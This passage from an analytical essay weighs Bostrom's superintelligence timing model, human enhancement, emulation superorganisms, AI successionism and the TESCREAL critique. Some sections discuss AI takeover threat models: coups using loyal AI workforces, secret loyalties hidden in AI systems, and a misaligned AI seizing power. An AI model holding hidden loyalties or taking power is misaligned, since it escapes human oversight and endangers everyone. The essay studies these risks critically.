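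Another commenter complained that Bostrom barely considers whether ordinary biotechnology could defeat ageing first. He does discuss what would follow if it did. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a fifty-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now, and most could expect to survive it. Transhumanists who fear AI would have a good reason to fund research on ageing even if the resulting treatment worked only half as well, since it would make them less desperate.

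### Young and old

People of different ages should want different launch dates. In Bostrom's basic model, a person should stop waiting when the risk from AI falls to

(m − 0.0007) / (m + r)

Here m is her own chance of dying in the next year and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. The table gives approximate ages for Americans.

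| Chance of dying in the next year | Approximate age | Risk from AI at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 40 | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 60 | 8 per cent |
| 2.5 per cent | Early seventies | 19 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Mid-eighties | 48 per cent |

At a risk of 20 per cent, the eighty-five-year-old would launch today, while the forty-year-old would wait for years. She would become less patient as she aged. Bostrom argues that people who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner. The argument seems right for someone with a painful and incurable disease. It is less clear for poor people in general, because they would need to trust the owners of a superintelligence to share its benefits.

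Some people think that seventy years make a full life and anything more is a bonus. On this view, an early launch risks young people's chance of a full life in return for extra years that matter much less. Bostrom replies that people value extra years less when they expect to spend them sick and lonely, and that restored health would change this. He again cites the study of hospital patients over eighty, and adds that the people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks old people have had enough of life, but it doesn't make it fair to risk a child's chance of reaching seventy so that someone who has already reached it can live another seventy years.

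### Gambling with other people's lives

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that risking everyone's life requires informed consent, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent before a dangerous operation. He admits that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

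Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by pointing out that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the risks. He is entitled to do the analysis without settling who should decide. But a surgical patient risks only their own life, whereas if half the world consented to superintelligence, the other half would face the same risk. Majority consent would be far better than a decision by a few companies, but it would still expose billions of people to a risk they had refused. A majority that chose delay would also be deciding for dying people who wanted to take the chance. Those people would at least die of diseases they already had, and most of us think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

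Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. He argues that it roughly cancels out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. Concern for people who don't exist yet isn't offset in this way.

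One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that a modest concern for future generations could greatly delay the best launch date. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, people who think only of themselves would wait eight months and live 1,120 years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 per cent, and they would still expect to live about 1,008 years. Another commenter cited a survey that suggests people don't find human extinction uniquely bad when they are asked in the simplest way, but they would only have to care about it a little to accept this trade.

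Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and is therefore worth studying alone. Haggstrom thinks this makes it too easy for Bostrom to disown his conclusions while policymakers act on them. Bostrom states the paper's limits clearly in its title and introduction, but a phrase like "swift to harbor" is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

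### Does cryonics reduce the hurry?

People who sign up for cryonics might later be revived if they die during a delay. If a frozen person has a probability c of revival after a successful launch, her yearly chance of dying permanently while she waits falls from m to m × (1 − c). For someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and a 20 per cent chance of revival, the risk at which she should stop waiting falls from 8 per cent to about 6 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of revival, it falls to about 4 per cent.

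Cryonics makes more difference to the choice between now and never. If a frozen person had a 10 per cent chance of another 1,400 years even without superintelligence, she could expect about 180 years without it, and the threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 87. A commenter argued that anyone willing to accept a large risk of killing everyone for a chance at immortality should prefer to bet on cryonics, which endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, and he thinks there is some chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. The commenter's argument is a good reason to sign up, but very few people have done so, and cryonics does nothing for the rest.

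### A year, a decade or a lifetime

Transhumanists who want roughly the same future disagree about how long they can wait for it. In 2026 one who had once lectured on gene editing and brain devices published a lament on LessWrong for the future those technologies had seemed to make possible. The writer believed that transhumanists had lost to people racing to build AI, and that the conservatives they used to argue with had never been able to stop anything. A doctor replied that biology had only ever been a means of living longer and becoming more capable, and that aligned AI would get him there faster. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Someone else said that without AI, everyone in the discussion would die before biology succeeded. A scientist who works on growing human eggs from stem cells wished that more talented people would do the same instead of working on AI.

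Amodei has moved towards caution. His essay of January 2026 ended with the words "We have no time to lose", which appalled Haggstrom, but in September Amodei called for a slowdown that would give the world an extra year or two. At the present death rate, about 1.5 per cent of today's population would die during a two-year delay. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent today, the delay would have to lower it to a little under 19 per cent to be worthwhile for people now alive. Safety research that removed a tenth of the risk each year would lower it to about 16 per cent, but removing only a hundredth each year would leave it at 19.6 per cent, too high to justify the delay. So even someone who cares only about people now alive should welcome the extra time if researchers can make reasonable progress.

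But human amplification would probably need a pause of about forty years, during which about half of the people now alive would die. Even if AI were perfectly safe afterwards, the pause would leave people now alive better off on average only if the risk of AI killing everyone today were above roughly 50 per cent. Yudkowsky, who thinks present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, can recommend such a pause for their sake, whereas someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent would have to recommend it for the sake of people not yet born.

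## What happens to everyone who does not upgrade?

Whether people hurry or wait, some will never upgrade. A devout Catholic might refuse, a poor family might be unable to pay, and a government might forbid its citizens to try. If the upgrades worked, these people would share the world with others who could outthink them at everything.

A person far more capable than everyone else poses much the same problem as a powerful AI with unintended goals. If she could plan further ahead than the people watching her, and persuade them whenever they objected, nobody could check her reasoning or take her power away. She would at least start with human motives, although the upgrades and the power might corrupt them. In some ways she would be harder to supervise than an AI. Developers can test an AI in thousands of invented situations before they release it, and they can legally switch it off. An upgraded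 person would remember each test when she took the next, and no decent country would imprison her just for being too intelligent.

### One person, a small group or everyone

How dangerous this is depends on how many people upgrade. Suppose a country has ten million people, an upgrade makes someone as powerful as a thousand ordinary people, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power.

| People who upgrade | Their combined power | Combined power of everyone else |
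|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 million | 9 million |

A single upgraded person would be no match for the rest of the country, but ten thousand of them acting together would equal it. (Power doesn't really add up like this. A few organised people can rule a disorganised crowd, so a small group is probably more dangerous than the table suggests.)

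Many transhumanists answer that upgrades should be available to everyone. The sociologist James Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should make safe enhancements universally accessible. If most people upgraded, they could restrain any few who tried to rule. This would help protect people who accept the upgrade, but not those who go without it. In a country of ten million where one million had upgraded, no upgraded person could dominate the other upgraded people, but the remaining nine million might together have less than a hundredth of the country's power. They would depend on the goodwill of the upgraded or on disagreements among them.

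According to the essay in The Nation, most people would probably never get the chance, because "tech oligarchs" would keep the digital afterlife for themselves. That is a guess about the oligarchs' characters, and companies usually earn more by selling to everyone than by hoarding a product. Mobile phones, for example, reached most of the world's poor within a few decades. The delay may matter more than the final price. If each upgrade reaches ordinary buyers five years after the first customers, and upgrades improve ability by 5 per cent a year, the first customers will always be about 1.3 times as able as everyone else, a gap that a democracy could tolerate. With the same delay, they will be 32 times as able if ability doubles every year.

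Universal access also gives dangerous abilities to more people. If an upgrade enabled anyone to design a plague, and one person in 100 million wanted to, 80 of the world's eight billion people would be both willing and able to do it.

### Loyal copies and loyal machines

Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse, as soldiers sometimes do when told to fire on a crowd. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explained how emulation could remove this restraint. A ruler would save a copy of one mind, test it in staged situations until she was sure of its loyalty, and then run as many copies as she needed for an army, a police force and a civil service. Because experience might change a copy's loyalties, she would replace each one after a short period of work with a fresh copy from the same saved state, deleting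 the old one.

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Some people might join one willingly. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is what matters could regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking.

There could be enough copies to watch every other resident individually. Shulman thought such a force could prohibit weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also suggested that two governments that didn't trust each other could send out joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side, and then return the inspectors to their saved states so that they took no secrets home. But he feared that superorganisms would win wars because they could accept losses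 that ordinary people would find terrible. If winning a nuclear war meant losing 90 per cent of a country's inhabitants, a superorganism could just make more copies.

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. People are loyal to families and firms, much less so to nations, and hardly at all to the world. A workforce copied from one mind would also adapt badly, since the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of cooperation more easily, so emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than ours but wouldn't unite the world. This argument is persuasive about the economy but less reassuring about the police, because they can keep people down without being innovative.

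Computing power would limit such a force at first. If one emulation needs about a thousand of today's standard AI chips, a police force of a million would need a billion of them. Ordinary AI systems will probably be able to do much of the same work sooner and with far fewer chips. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. The leaders of an institution could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, somebody could build a hard-to-detect secret loyalty into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities, such as weapons design and strategic planning. Forethought, which published the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters in its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

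Alignment in the narrow sense would not protect anyone here, since the plotters would need their AI to do exactly what they intended. They would also have to trust it, because they couldn't let many other people supervise it, and a misaligned AI might use the opportunity to take power for itself.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. The same rules would make sense for upgrades, because a country whose generals all had implants from one company would have to place a lot of trust in that company. Spreading power among a few dozen rivals is a compromise between monopoly and universal access. The rivals could check one another without everyone gaining the ability to make a plague, but everyone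 else would depend on the rivals not colluding.

### Would posthumans have a higher moral status?

If posthumans had a moral status as far above ours as we think ours is above a pig's, they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit. Most people think a surgeon may kill a pig to save a human patient but may not kill another human, because they give humans a higher moral status.

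In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that there could be beings with a higher moral status than persons. On his view, personhood is a threshold, and everyone who reaches it has the same status, however far they exceed it. This fits how we treat one another. For example, Einstein had no more right to life than his postman. Buchanan still doubted that higher status was possible in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David DeGrazia.

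Jeff McMahan took the possibility of a higher moral status than ours more seriously in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). If humans have a higher status than animals because our mental capacities are greater, it is hard to explain why beings as far above us in capacity as we are above animals wouldn't have a higher status still. The claim that the last threshold lies just below the human level is suspiciously convenient for us. Agar (2012) argues that "post-persons" with a superior status are possible. He thinks beings below a given status can't adequately describe what it takes to have it, so our inability to say what lies above personhood is poor evidence that nothing does. He concludes that creating post-persons would be bad and that we should avoid actions that risk it. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, agrees with Buchanan's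 critics that Buchanan's answer fails, but offers a different one.

I don't think comparing capacities can settle what posthumans would owe people who don't upgrade, because we have never met beings more capable than us and so can't test our intuitions about them. But some of our claims on others don't seem to depend on rank. For example, a toothache hurts just as much whether or not someone more intelligent exists. If a posthuman used her intelligence to argue that other people's pain mattered less, they would have reason to suspect her motives.

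Equal status wouldn't solve everything either. If every emulation had a vote, a candidate could copy herself a million times before an election. Digital minds might also get far more happiness than we do from each unit of energy, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom consider in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A rule that gave everyone's happiness equal weight would then send nearly all the energy to them.

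### Replacement, coexistence or staying as we are

Some people would like upgraded humans to replace ordinary ones eventually. In the best version of this future, nobody is forced to upgrade. If half of the ordinary people in each generation upgraded, and their children were born upgraded, less than 1 per cent of the population would still be ordinary after seven generations, or about two centuries. Nobody would have died to bring this about, and the descendants might keep everything their ancestors valued and add to it. However, the later choices might not be very free, because parents who would rather not upgrade their daughter might give in if no employer would otherwise hire her.

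Coexistence fits better with morphological freedom, which includes the right to refuse enhancement. About 400,000 Amish live in North America without most modern technology, and their numbers are growing fast. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But the Amish flourish because a much more powerful society respects their choice and defends their land, protections that many indigenous peoples did not get from the powerful societies they met.

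Shulman and Bostrom suggest that sharing resources between humans and digital minds could be surprisingly easy. Suppose digital minds got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent. Someone who cared only about total happiness would think this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans could still be very rich, because a civilization that spread through space would have far more than ten thousand times our present resources.

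Other people want humanity to stay much as it is. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, Bakewell, a historian of humanism, says that transhumanists and people who would be content for humanity to disappear are opposites, but that both assume present humanity is "something to be left behind". As a humanist, she can't happily contemplate either future. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's AI utopias, and that respondents did not find them desirable. Opinions about imaginary futures may change when someone offers a cure for dementia, but a movement that wants to transform everyone's world should worry about this poll.

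The Serbian astronomer Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, thinks this "mere humanism" is unstable. He asks whether a society devoted to it would have to ban advanced AI and the settlement of space, and how it would stop a fanatic with weapons of mass destruction. He also objects that it gives future people no say. These are good questions, especially the one about enforcement, since one country could break the agreement and transform itself. But future people wouldn't get a say in the upgrades either. Ćirković points out that extinction prevents any further choices, and that is the best reason to stay roughly as we are for now. A society of ordinary humans could still decide to become posthuman in 2200, whereas a posthuman society might be unable or unwilling to go back.

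### Machines as heirs

AI successionists think the world should pass to machines that were never human. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988) and developed it in *Robot* (1999). He regarded future machines as humanity's children, built in our image, and thought we should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves first.

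Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks something of the kind is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
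4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Therefore the future belongs to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

A treaty could make the first step of the argument false. The fourth step fairly describes what happened between humans and other apes, but not what happens among humans, since the most intelligent people do not run the world. Even if the argument is sound, the fact that something will happen is no reason to welcome it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because the light of our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

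Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, has built a movement around this hope. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium on a "Worthy Successor" that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have joys and moral insights that we can't imagine, he thought we should let it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because the human spirit would live on in AI that had learned from human writing.

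Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of belief, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, was there to disagree. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says few people hold the view but they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may be one of them. In 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for taking the side of humans.

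Musk's position has become harder to read. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took it to mean that we are building a successor species. The post does sound that way, but Musk didn't say that humans should disappear, and a joking post is weak evidence of what he has concluded. A month later he talked about using Neuralink to treat neck and back pain.

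Most alignment researchers reject successionism. Samuel reports that its supporters think it wrong to align AI with human values, since AIs could become our moral superiors. But without some kind of alignment, they have no reason to expect a worthy successor. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would be far more capable than we are, but it might feel nothing and would leave a universe with nothing good in it. So anyone who wants a worthy successor first has to solve most of the problem alignment researchers are working on. The torch comparison doesn't support replacement either, because lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. Even if the spread of consciousness matters most, machines could carry it to other stars while humans kept the Earth.

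People who hope to upgrade themselves have a more personal objection. They want to live for ten thousand years, and it is no comfort to them that a machine might do so instead. Torres draws a fair distinction between transformed versions of us and machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Robin Hanson writes that future AIs are our descendants, and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants even when they are strange. However, natural selection gave us those instincts because descendants carry our genes, which AIs would not. Even parents who love their children don't usually accept that the children may kill them. More importantly, we don't have to follow an instinct just because natural selection favours it.

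*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea spreads because people who are building something they think is dangerous feel better if they can see replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may be true of some of them, but the idea could be comforting and still be correct.

Several prominent people have rejected the idea that AI should replace humanity. Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that the successionists were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that such efforts should be a crime. Sam Altman had once said that humanity had two options, one of which was to be a bootloader, but in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that we should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI".

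But someone can reject extinction and still expect humans to lose control. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), Teslo described a conversation with someone building AI at a big laboratory who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a machine, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared death more. Torres objects to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people willingly hand all power to virtuous superintelligences. These humans would be alive and perhaps very comfortable, but roughly in the position of well-loved pets.

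### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think transhumanists, successionists and AI safety researchers have more in common than they admit. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a singularity and want to bring it about safely. Modern cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe. Rationalists here are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

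Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They argue that the bundle's promises of utopia distract from harms AI already causes, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers and the concentration of power. They also argue that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because, unlike a bridge or a medicine, it has no defined use to test it for. They recommend building AI for narrow purposes instead.

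The history is partly right. Extropians, rationalists and transhumanists shared email lists, and the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised. Torres also knows these circles first-hand, having belonged to them from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026). But shared origins don't make people agree. Yudkowsky wants to ban what Altman is building, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. Grouping both sides of the main argument about AI into a single movement can't show which side is right. The link to eugenics has the same weakness, because embryo selection could be wise or foolish whatever Julian Huxley thought. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the label, and many AI safety researchers would accept most of it.

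Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, attacks similar targets in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks that superintelligence, space colonies and endless life are fantasies that flatter billionaires, and that humanity's worst problems are social. "Technology can't heal the world," he writes. "We have to do that ourselves." He wants much higher taxes on the very rich, but admits that he doesn't know what should replace the hope of an immortal future in space.

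Ćirković's review of Becker's book is so hostile that its arguments are sometimes hard to find among the insults. He once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, so he is defending his own field. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by saying that superintelligence is impossible while wanting strict rules to stop companies from developing it. But the two positions are consistent. A company drilling for oil that isn't there can still poison a river, and Becker thinks the attempt to build superintelligence is already wasting money and giving a few men too much power.

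Ćirković is more convincing when he says that Becker separates technological and social problems too sharply. Sewers and vaccines, for example, needed taxes and public trust as well as engineers. His review also covers *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), in which the critic Adam Kirsch groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who want humanity to vanish. Ćirković replies that most living transhumanists regard human extinction as neither necessary nor desirable. Torres would answer that extinction would follow regardless of what they want.

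### From useless to removed

Torres thinks coexistence is "totally implausible". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans.
2. Humans would still take up space and resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

Therefore ordinary humans would not last long.

The biophysicist Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, denies the first step about AI. He says a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of us because we are incredibly useful. We might be useful for a while, as horses were until tractors and lorries replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States then fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, because their owners stopped breeding them, even though nobody set out to exterminate them. Humans might dwindle in the same way if posthumans controlled the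 resources needed to raise a family.

Even if humans would be useless to posthumans, Torres's conclusion also depends on posthumans keeping only what they could use. Humans don't behave like that. We look after grandparents who can no longer work and cats that have never caught a mouse. Most of the horses left in rich countries are there because people like them. If posthumans kept some concern for humans, they could leave us alone even if they had no use for us.

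Even weak concern for us might be enough. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilization that captured all the rest could leave us our whole share and give up almost nothing. But a civilization with no concern for us would have no reason to give up even that. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky pointed out that Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, won't give you $77 just because it is a similarly tiny fraction of his wealth. Yudkowsky was writing about misaligned machines, and he is probably right about them. Alignment researchers are trying to make sure that a superintelligence cares about us, and a careful upgrader would try to preserve that concern in herself. Torres's inference fails if either succeeds.

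Ćirković answers Torres's kind of argument with examples from biology, where new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds and lizards flourish alongside mammals. These examples show that replacement isn't inevitable, which is all he claims, but they aren't very comforting. Microbes that can't use oxygen, another of his examples, survived the rise of those that can, but today they live mainly in places like swamp mud and our intestines. A closer comparison might be the other human species. Neanderthals and several others were alive 100,000 years ago, and only *Homo sapiens* is left.

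Even posthumans who cared about us might care in the wrong way. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Whatever he meant, a being that cared only about happiness might replace sad humans with cheerful ones and think it was helping us. People who don't upgrade would need posthumans to respect their wishes as well as their welfare. They might also refuse posthuman rule, however kind. Torres points out that advocates of an AI utopia have thought little about how to get there when most people don't want it, and suggests that the transition could lead to war.

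Competition could also defeat good intentions, because posthumans who spent resources on humans might lose out to rivals who didn't. Shulman expected that cheap copies of emulated workers would push wages for most jobs below what a human needs to live on, while the economy perhaps doubled every few weeks. The property and contracts that Hanson trusts might partly protect humans. If the economy doubled every month, someone who had invested $1,000 in a fund that grew with it would have about $4 million after a year, while her neighbour who owned nothing and lived on his wages would be unable to buy food. Both would depend on the posthumans, she to keep enforcing property laws that ordinary humans had written, and he to tax and share some of the new wealth.
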